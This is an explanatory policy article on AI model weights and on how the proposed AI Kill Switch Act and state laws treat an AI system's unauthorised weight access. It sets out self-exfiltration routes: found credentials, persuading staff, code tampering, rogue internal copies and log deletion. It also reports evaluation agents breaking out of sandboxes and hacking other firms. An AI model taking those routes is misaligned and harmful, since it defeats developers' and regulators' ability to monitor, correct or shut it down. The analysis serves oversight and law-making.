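# When an AI system obtains its own model weights: why laws would treat it as loss of control

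## What model weights are and what it means for an AI system to take them

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. Developers store them as files and load them into memory to run the model. Anyone with a full set of weights, enough computing power and fairly standard software can run the model without its developer's help or permission. Companies therefore guard the weights of their most capable models against competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services.

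Since about 2023, researchers have also worried that an AI system might take its own weights. A model that can operate a computer might find its weights, copy them, and perhaps keep running where its developer cannot switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, lists an AI system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario. Whether that label fits depends on what weights physically are and what an AI system would have to do to access them.

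### What the numbers are and where they sit

The programs behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment. The connection strengths are the weights. A unit that receives 3 and 5 over connections with weights 0.2 and −0.1 computes 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input, and "parameter" and "weight" mean nearly the same thing. Current general-purpose models have billions or trillions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers.

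An algorithm sets these values during training. A language model starts with random weights and makes bad guesses about the next word in a passage. After each batch of guesses, the algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then adjust the same weights further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a very long list of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy.

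A file of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, which doubles the size, and they can compress each parameter to half a byte with some loss of quality, which halves it. At any of these sizes, the file is far too big to email, but an ordinary data-centre connection can transfer it if nobody limits the traffic.

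Developers also rarely keep just one copy of the weights. During training, they save snapshots, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint may include the training algorithm's running records, which can make it several times larger than the finished weights. Developers store finished models and back them up, and research teams make copies to train further for special purposes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one possible mistake, in which a training job on a shared cluster writes intermediate weights to a location every user can read. Each server that answers users' questions also holds its own copy in the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that this copy is loaded when the service starts and stays there for as long as it runs, typically in large unbroken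 blocks that make it a steady target for an intruder.

### Why running on weights is different from reading them

A model runs on its weights but has them only in the sense that a person has neurons. When someone types a question, software cuts the text into small pieces and converts them to numbers. The accelerators put those numbers through the layers and produce a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The weights act as multipliers at every step, but they are never part of the model's input. In the example above, the next layer receives only the sum, 0.1, which countless pairs of weights other than 0.2 and −0.1 would also have given. A chatbot asked to recite its weights can therefore only make numbers up.

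A model can read weights only if something supplies them as data, which researchers have tried with small networks. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), AI agents received the disguised weights of small open language models in a Python session and had to answer questions about them or edit them to change what the models did. In a simpler test, reported in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers pasted the weights of game-playing networks into a prompt and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, which Atari game each network had learned to play. Claude identified three of the four games and failed on the other in all five attempts. These results suggest that a model can interpret raw weights to some extent, at least when the network is tiny. But an AI system can copy a file without understanding it, so the difficulty of interpreting a trillion numbers does not prevent the system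 from copying them.

### How an agent could reach the files

A plain chatbot cannot move files, because its output only goes to a screen. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it act on computers. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command.

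How easily an agent could take its own weights depends on which computer runs its commands. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* distinguishes three machines that people tend to lump together as "the machine the AI is on". The inference server holds the weights and produces text. The scaffold server keeps the agent's loop going. The execution server runs the code the agent writes. When a Claude agent works on somebody's laptop, the commands run on the laptop, but the weights are in a data centre run by or for Anthropic. The agent could try to break into the data centre, but it would start with no advantage over any other outside hacker.

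An agent that does research inside an AI company starts much closer to the weights. Suppose its commands run on a machine with a network route to the storage that holds the checkpoints. The storage system checks for a valid credential (a password, key or access token), but not whether a person or an AI sent the request. If the agent can find a credential with permission to read those files, it can copy them with one ordinary command. Some agents will also have good reasons to handle weights. Redwood Research thinks that certain experiments probably require putting weights on the execution server. The developer permits this access, but it becomes a problem if the same credential also opens other folders that the agent isn't permitted to read.

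The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, explains why the company rebuilt its own. The earlier design kept credentials in the same environment as the code that Claude wrote, so an attacker who hid instructions in material Claude was reading could get the credentials just by having Claude inspect its environment. The engineers considered using weaker credentials, but that would have meant relying on assumptions about what Claude could not do with them, and Claude kept improving. They moved the credentials out of the sandbox instead.

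Sandboxes can fail, and OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into third-party systems. But an agent that leaves its sandbox has escaped from the execution server, and the weights are normally stored elsewhere. In a LessWrong forum debate, *But have the weights left the server* (2026), the opening post called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of the weights had got out. Several replies held that the separation of servers made this unlikely. One sceptic agreed but still wanted the company to prove it.

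### Five events that the word "take" covers

"An AI system took its own weights" could describe several things that differ greatly in how much harm they do and how easily a developer can undo them.

| Event | Term | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system becomes able to read its weights without permission | Unauthorised weight access | A route to some copy, and a credential or security flaw that opens it |
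| The system changes its weights | No settled term | Permission to write to the files, or influence over a training run |
| The system copies its weights out of its developer's or operator's computers | Self-exfiltration | Some means of getting the files read, an outbound connection and a destination |
| The system sets up a working copy elsewhere | Self-replication | Weights, software to run them and a good deal of computing power |
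| A copy runs without permission on the developer's own computers | Unauthorised internal copy | The developer's chips, and either weights or a connection to a server that has them loaded |

These events are listed roughly in the order a theft would follow, but few of them depend on the earlier ones. Access can happen without the others. For example, an agent looks through a storage system, finds that it can open a checkpoint, and goes back to its task. No data has moved, and the developer can withdraw the credential the same day.

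An agent must read the weights to edit them precisely. But an agent with permission to launch training jobs can alter them without reading them itself, by choosing the training data and letting the training software read and write the weights. Changing the stored file does not affect a model that is already running, because the server loaded its copy at start-up. The new weights take effect when a person or an automatic process loads the changed file.

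An AI system can also self-exfiltrate without opening the weight files. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed three routes in his 2023 essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*: the model persuades an employee to take the weights out, tricks an employee into doing so, or exploits a security flaw. In the first two, a person with valid permissions copies the weights. Redwood Research describes another indirect route, in which an agent contributes a change to the company's code that makes the company's own servers send the weights out. It considers tampering with code or infrastructure probably the best method that needs no help from staff, at a company where AI systems do most of the work. A rule based on "access" could therefore miss self-exfiltration, which is more serious than access alone, unless the rule also counts access through a person or another program.

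A terabyte of weights in a rented storage account does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, so self-exfiltration does not guarantee self-replication. Nor does self-replication always require self-exfiltration, because some developers publish their weights. An agent built on such an open-weight model can download its own weights like anyone else and needs only somewhere to run them. Leike remarked that these models are in effect "already exfiltrated" on release, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer cannot close a model again after opening it. The idea of unauthorised access to weights hardly makes sense for these models.

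An unauthorised internal copy stays within the developer's own systems. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this "persistent rogue internal deployment" and treats it as a separate pathway to harm from self-exfiltration. It comes in two versions. In one, the agent loads weights onto chips it can already use and starts a second agent there, outside the monitoring that the developer applies to the first. In the other, the agent writes only a new scaffold, which sends requests to the company's regular inference server. Strictly speaking, this second version creates no new copy of the weights and gives the agent no access to them, because the scaffold uses the authorised copy. Redwood Research expects this version to be easier to prevent, because the developer can monitor requests as they reach the inference server.

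One participant in *But have the weights left the server* suggested that an agent could also operate from outside, by taking its harness and some stolen credentials, leaving the weights where they are, and continuing to buy or steal time on the developer's servers. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect runaway AI systems, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that as more of a model's ability comes from computation at the time of use, weight exfiltration becomes "a less central concern" and what an agent does with its connection to a provider matters more. They have a point, since renting is easier than moving a terabyte of weights and finding hardware to run them. But an agent that rents depends on the provider, who can cancel a credential on discovering the misuse. The provider has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

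### Theft by people, and imitation

In all five events, the AI system initiates the event. When a spy or a disgruntled employee steals weights, the files and the security measures are the same, but a person decides where the copy goes and what it does. Leike made this distinction and also described a case that combines the two, in which the model exfiltrates itself because someone inside or outside the company told it to. Investigators who found only a missing file might have trouble telling these cases apart.

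Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student ends up with different weights, often far fewer of them, and the teacher's files stay where they were. Distillation can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Security writers sometimes classify distillation as theft. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) puts both distillation and insiders taking the files under "model theft", which is reasonable for a company worried about its intellectual property. But the difference matters when asking whether an AI system has escaped its developer's control, because the student is a new and usually weaker model, and whoever trained it controls it.

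### Where the terms come from

The term "self-exfiltration" goes back to Leike's essay. Security professionals already used "exfiltration" to mean smuggling data out of a network. Leike asked whether a model could "steal" its own weights and copy them to an external server that the model's owner does not control, and he called this the key question for the danger that a model does not share its developer's aims. He considered a model to be under someone's control if they could take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. The *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes his rule of thumb for the near term, which was whether the model "is running on your servers". He thought the best models of 2023 were still poor at the dangerous tasks that researchers had begun to measure.

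One group measuring this was ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. Its first public report, also from 2023, set out to test whether agents could acquire resources, create copies of themselves and adapt to new challenges. The announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". Exfiltration and replication are often discussed together, but they are different stages. Leike pointed out that replication skills matter only once a model is already out, whether by exfiltration or by deliberate release. He also expected models to gain these skills more easily, since many more people can set up a server than can steal from an AI company.

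### Loss of control, and what a trigger is

Loss of control generally means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus, particularly on whether the loss must be permanent. They proposed three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines the term narrowly: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises much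 of this literature for never explaining what control is.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts an existing distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or resist oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind. Passive loss of control can happen without the weights leaving the place where they are meant to be stored.

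Unauthorised weight access doesn't fit these definitions well. By Leike's rule of thumb, the developer is still in control because the model is still on its servers. By the *International AI Safety Report*'s standard, loss of control has not yet occurred. Stix and colleagues note, however, that in cybersecurity "loss of control" can simply mean unauthorised access to personal data. In that sense, the developer loses control of the weight file as soon as an agent can open it, but this doesn't settle whether the developer has also lost control of the AI system.

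A law can sensibly act on the smaller loss. A trigger is an event defined in law whose occurrence creates a duty or a power. Data-breach laws, for example, require a company to tell customers when someone accesses their records without permission, even if no one has yet misused the records. Legislators choose such triggers because officials can establish that they have happened, and because they come early enough for a response to help. A power to order a shutdown would be of little use if it began only when control was already impossible to regain. The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the trigger sets off. If it sets off a duty to report, the result is some paperwork, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the result could be a government order to shut a system down.

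## The weight-access clause in the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The section would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut those systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Unauthorised weight access appears near the end of the text, as the last of four examples in a definition.

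Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, the date in the U.S. House record. Lieu's office posted a draft of the text dated July 13, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines for the introduced version. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

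### Which companies and systems the bill covers

Two definitions, both based partly on money, decide who must comply. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that owns its chips must still work out what renting them would have cost. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour for one accelerator, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about seven months on 10,000 accelerators. If the rental price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching the threshold. The bill does not specify whether failed training runs and experiments count towards the total.

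A "covered entity" is one that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and makes it available to third parties, for example as a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. A model released in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not cover a company's newest and most capable model until the January after its release at the earliest.

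The same difficulty is greater for a model that a company never offers to outsiders. The bill's requirements about third parties and revenue are in its definition of the company, while its definition of the technology contains only the $100 million test. A company could qualify because of its public chatbot, and then have to be able to shut down any "covered technology of such covered entity", including an expensive model that it uses only in-house. On this reading, the bill would also cover new models from the start, as long as the company had sold enough of an older one that it still offered. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties.

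The wording supports that reading, but the sponsors' description suggests the other one. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", and the new section's title includes "deployment-corrections". Under either reading, the bill would not cover a company with no commercial product, however capable its models were.

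This uncertainty matters because an agent working inside an AI company starts much closer to the weights than a customer's agent does. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments". H.R. 9917 would require incident reporting but might not make internal deployments more visible.

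The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the question by rule. It would have to update both definitions through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 90 days of enactment and every year after. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), CISA would also determine which security incidents the bill covers, but the July 13 draft gives it no power to redefine those incidents. The agency could bring in-house models under the bill, but only Congress could change the weight-access clause or the exemption for tests.

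### What the clause requires

The duty to report and the power to order a shutdown both depend on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
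- a "loss-of-control scenario", a term that S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, had already defined.

The Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples. Three are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions or operational rules without authorisation, and subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The other is "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights of such technology".

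Those words require neither copying nor harm. An agent that opens a checkpoint for a second satisfies them, as does one that sends a terabyte of weights abroad. Other unintended conduct counts on its own only if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

#### An unintended goal

Suppose a developer tells an agent to speed up a training job. The agent finds a credential nobody gave it and opens its own weight files, because measuring them is the quickest way to finish. The agent is pursuing its assigned goal, but by an unauthorised method.

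Whether weight access alone counts as a loss-of-control scenario depends on how "including" is read. Lawyers normally read it as introducing examples of the category just described. On that reading, weight access counts only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, so without such a goal there is no loss-of-control scenario. On the other reading, Congress would be declaring each listed event a loss of control, whatever the system was trying to achieve. That rule is simpler to apply but fits the grammar less well.

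DHS could try to avoid the problem by arguing that reaching the weights was itself an unintended goal. The bill refers to "a goal", which need not mean a final goal. But almost any unwanted action has some unwanted intermediate aim, so under this reading the goal requirement would exclude hardly anything. The provision on deaths and damage instead refers to unintended "conduct", so a court would probably assume that the drafters meant something different by "goal".

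Lieu's own argument for the bill weighs against a goal requirement. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed about the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Lieu wrote that the model was not malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework", and that this should worry readers more. If the main danger is an agent that will do anything to complete its assigned task, a law should not apply only when the agent is pursuing some other task.

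The goal requirement also weakens the best practical argument for using weight access as a trigger: officials can establish whether it happened. Storage logs may show that a credential opened a file, but they will not show what the agent wanted, and the agent's written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The concealment provision avoids this problem in some cases because it has no goal requirement. An agent that deletes the log entry after opening its weights would cause a covered incident whatever its goal.

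#### "Attaining" and "access"

"Attaining" implies success, so a failed attempt to reach the weights would not satisfy the clause. It could still be a loss-of-control scenario under the general definition, because the four listed instances are not exhaustive. The general definition could also cover a model that persuades an employee to copy its weights out, which the clause might not cover.

The bill does not define "access". It might mean being able to read the weight files or actually reading them, but it cannot mean using the weights to produce output, because every model does that whenever it runs. If being able to read them is enough, the event happens as soon as an agent holds a working credential. This definition gives the earliest warning, but the event might leave no trace in the storage logs. Actually reading the files is more likely to leave a record, but by then the agent may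 have copied them.

#### "Authorization"

Permission must come from the developer or operator, "as the case may be", and the bill does not cover cases where they disagree. A cloud company that hosts a model might let an agent move weight files even though the developer's contract forbids any agent from touching them.

It is also unclear whether permission means a technical setting or a person's decision. US courts have struggled with a similar question about human hackers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the federal anti-hacking law by looking up a licence plate for money. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use the database. The Court left open whether only technical barriers matter or whether written policies count too. Judges would not have to follow that case when interpreting H.R. 9917, but they would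 face the same choice whenever an agent's instructions forbade something its credentials allowed.

#### "The model weights of such technology"

A covered technology is an AI *system*, which can include the software around a model, but weights belong to models. A system may use several models, and a model may be shared by several systems. The bill also doesn't define "model weights", so it is unclear whether access to only some of the weight files would count. Large models are usually stored in many pieces, and an agent with one piece out of fifty could not run the model.

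### Eight cases

The results in the table assume that the company and its system meet the thresholds. Except in the last row, they also assume that no test is under way.

| Case | Does it satisfy the weight-access clause? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent converts its own weight files to another format, as assigned | No | The developer authorised the access |
| An agent receives storage permission by mistake | Unclear | A mistaken permission may or may not be authorisation |
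| An agent has administrator rights but never opens the files | No, if the developer granted the rights | The agent did not attain anything without permission |
| An agent copies a sibling model or an earlier checkpoint | Sibling: probably not. Checkpoint: unclear | The weights may belong to a different "technology" |
| An agent starts an unauthorised internal copy | Yes, if it breaks into the weight files to do so | An existing server can run a second agent without giving it the files |
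| A human thief uses the model to steal its weights | Probably | The developer intended neither the goal nor the access |
| An open-weight model downloads itself | No | The developer published the weights |
| Any of these happens during a test | No, if the exemption applies | The bill excludes structured testing |

The file-conversion case becomes harder if the agent converts the files and then sends a second copy to a rented server. This is self-exfiltration, the event people fear most, but the agent had permission to read the files and so never attained access without authorisation. DHS would have to rely on the general definition and show that the agent pursued an unintended goal. That should not be hard here, but it is odd that a clause about weights would not apply when an agent with permission to read them steals them.

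When a permission is set by mistake, a company's interests could distort its judgment about whether it has anything to report. For example, an engineer might make a storage folder readable by every job on a cluster, and an agent might then open a checkpoint there. The company could reasonably argue that the setting authorised the access, which would leave it nothing to report. It could also reasonably argue that an agent which came across the files while looking for something else had no unintended goal.

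The meaning of "access" matters when an agent gets administrator rights. Suppose an agent exploits a security flaw to get rights its developer did not grant, so that it can install some software. If access means reading the weights, the agent has not yet accessed them. If access means being able to read them, the agent gained access to its weights and everything else on the machine as soon as it got the rights, even though it had not looked for the weights. Many ordinary security incidents would then satisfy this part of the clause.

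The clause covers only the weights "of such technology", though an agent that copies a sibling model may do as much damage as one that copies itself, or more if the sibling is more capable. A checkpoint saved an hour before the end of training is so close to the finished model that excluding it would be absurd. A checkpoint from before safety training is harder to classify, and losing control of it might be worse. Congress could fix this by referring to the weights of any covered technology that the company holds.

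The clause applies to an unauthorised internal copy if the agent breaks into the weight files to make it. If the agent's job already includes loading weights for experiments, only the extra copy is unauthorised, not the access. Running a second agent through the company's regular server involves no weight access, so the concealment provision fits that case better, if the arrangement hides the second agent from monitoring.

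The clause's wording covers a human thief who uses the model, though this seems incidental. If a criminal tells a model to break into its developer's storage and the model does so, it has pursued a goal that the developer did not intend and reached its own weights without permission, even though it never resisted the person giving it instructions. The bill's power to suspend a particular account or user suits this case well. The result might change if the thief were running a stolen copy of the model, because the thief might then count as its "operator", a term the bill also leaves undefined. A thief who copies the files without using the model is outside the clause, because the model has not attained anything.

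Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a report that his office posted. That is roughly right in practice, but the bill does not exempt them. A company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from hosting the model could be a covered entity. The weight-access clause would not apply to its model, but the model could still cause any of the other incidents.

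### The testing exemption and the July 2026 breach

The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents in general and again from loss-of-control scenarios. Red-teaming means probing a system for flaws by attacking it or tempting it to misbehave. The bill defines it as adversarial testing that takes place in a controlled environment and simulates real-world conditions, but does not define "other structured testing".

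The exemption caused embarrassment as soon as the bill came out, because it seemed to exclude the incident that the sponsors' announcement said the bill was responding to. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during what the company called an internal evaluation. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* noted that the event "may not itself qualify for a shutdown order". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* went further and concluded that it "would fall outside the law entirely". The timing helps explain the mismatch. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement.

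HotHardware's conclusion is probably too strong. The evaluation was a test, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of it. Once the agents escaped, they were no longer in a controlled environment, so their later actions do not match the bill's definition of red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", for which the bill does not expressly require a controlled environment, and that the agents broke in only to pass the test.

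OpenAI would have other defences too. It had prompted the models to look for advanced ways of exploiting computer systems, so it could argue that the models pursued an intended goal by unintended means. Roll Call reported that the agents also used an unreleased model, which again raises the question about in-house models.

The same doubt applies to other incidents. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, and Lieu, the bill's sponsor, cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass it that year. If the exemption covers every escape that begins in a test, the bill would not apply to the hacks he cited.

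Some exemption is necessary, though, because evaluators deliberately try to make models misbehave. They might leave a credential for a decoy weight file where an agent will find it, and count how often the agent uses it. Without an exemption, each time the agent succeeded, the company could have to file a federal report within 15 days and could face a shutdown order. Companies that tested thoroughly would have the most to report, so the easiest way to comply would be to test less. Test results have also helped make the case for the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cited controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers when he supported it.

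Lieu gave CNBC a related reason for leaving development alone. "We don't slow down how they build their models", he said, explaining that the power to shut a model down would matter if a serious flaw appeared after the company finished it.

These arguments justify exempting what happens inside a test, but not a break-in at another company or an agent's reading of real weights that the testers never meant to expose. Congress could end the exemption when an agent reaches a system or file outside the test's planned limits. Decoy experiments would remain exempt, and a company would find it harder to avoid a report by calling ordinary internal work an evaluation.

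### From a report to a shutdown order

A company would have to report weight access to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the access itself would not put the company in breach of the law. If nobody noticed the access for months, the 15 days would start only once someone did. The bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never hear of the event.

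DHS could act before receiving the report. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. After determining that a covered incident had occurred, it could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The options include stopping the model from producing output, suspending particular accounts, cutting off all users and shutting the system down.

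When writing its rules on shutdown capability, DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or replacing it with an earlier version. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill requires proportionate action, but it does not require restrictions to be tried first. It also does not limit orders to the catastrophic risks that Lieu emphasises, because a covered incident is enough to justify one. If an agent had opened one checkpoint and gone back to its work, the proportionate response might be to withdraw a credential. The bill does not mention that option, but its list of measures is not exhaustive.

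A company that receives an order must preserve the system's model weights and telemetry, the automatic records of its activity. Investigators may need the weights to run the model again and find out why it acted as it did, so the company has to cut off the system's access to them without deleting them. The company must also notify users and operators as far as practicable and confirm to DHS that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

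The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to report an incident, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, less than even the lower maximum fine. DHS must take good faith and voluntary disclosure into account, and minor violations do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

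In an unclear case, such as the mistaken storage permission, the fines give a company a strong reason to report. But a report would also give DHS the evidence for an order, so the company also has a reason to decide that the event did not qualify.

### Reception and prospects

AI-safety groups welcomed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supported it as a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction, but thought that risk needed more work. The sponsors also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Such a requirement is much easier to support than any particular list of events that would let the government use that capability.

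Critics have objected both to the switch and to who would control it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) compared the scenarios behind the bill to science fiction and argued that a mandatory switch would itself cause disaster. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stressed that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Vague terms such as "access" and "authorization" strengthen that objection because they give whoever is in office more discretion.

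Lieu answers that the government already shuts models down, but with worse tools. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company took them offline. Lieu called this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options. H.R. 9917 offers intermediate options, but its risk thresholds are less clear, at least for weight access.

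Lieu wants the House to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. If it has not become law by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new House would be friendlier, because Democrats will control it and they elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he is also preparing a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure.

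Passage looks harder in the Senate. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a separate kill-switch bill, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, identifies the bill as the AI Emergency Button Act. It would have let the companies control the switch, and Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that it seemed the only achievable idea in the near term. H.R. 9917 would let the government order a shutdown, which is likely to meet more resistance.

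## How other laws define the event

Nearly all the state and international frameworks compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, require AI companies to protect their model weights. Lawmakers disagree about when a company should have to tell the government that this protection has failed. H.R. 9917 would require a report even if nobody was harmed. California and New York require one only if the failure causes death or injury, with an exception for some cases of deception. The European Union's rule has no injury condition and gives companies five days to report.

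### How "escape" dropped out of the state laws

Much of the American wording goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its definition of a safety incident included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. Most of those words describe something a person does or carelessly allows, but "escape" also fits an AI system moving the weights itself.

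SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the event to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. An agent that opened a checkpoint and went back to its task probably would not have met that test, while one that copied its weights to a rented server probably would have.

SB 1047 also contained the main idea of H.R. 9917. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The committee was analysing a version of SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, that only required developers to disclose whether they had that ability. SB 53 no longer requires even that disclosure.

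New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, originally defined the event much as SB 1047 did. It listed nearly the same incidents, including "escape", and required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident to the state's Attorney General and its homeland security division. Hochul had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced this definition with one modelled on California's SB 53.

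### California's injury condition

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The clause does not specify who took the weights, so it covers a spy, an employee or the model itself. That is sensible in a reporting rule, because a company may not know who was responsible when it discovers the incident.

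The injury condition was a late addition. The committee's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The condition makes the weight clause almost useless as an early warning. A theft could take months to become reportable under it, because someone first has to run the stolen model, the model has to contribute to an injury, and the developer has to connect that injury to the stolen copy.

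SB 53 also requires developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This emergency rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the theft looks dangerous.

The deception clause does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an agent falsified logs to hide the copying of its weights, the developer would have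 trouble arguing that the risk had not increased. If the agent instead used a credential that someone had left unsecured, there might be no deception to report.

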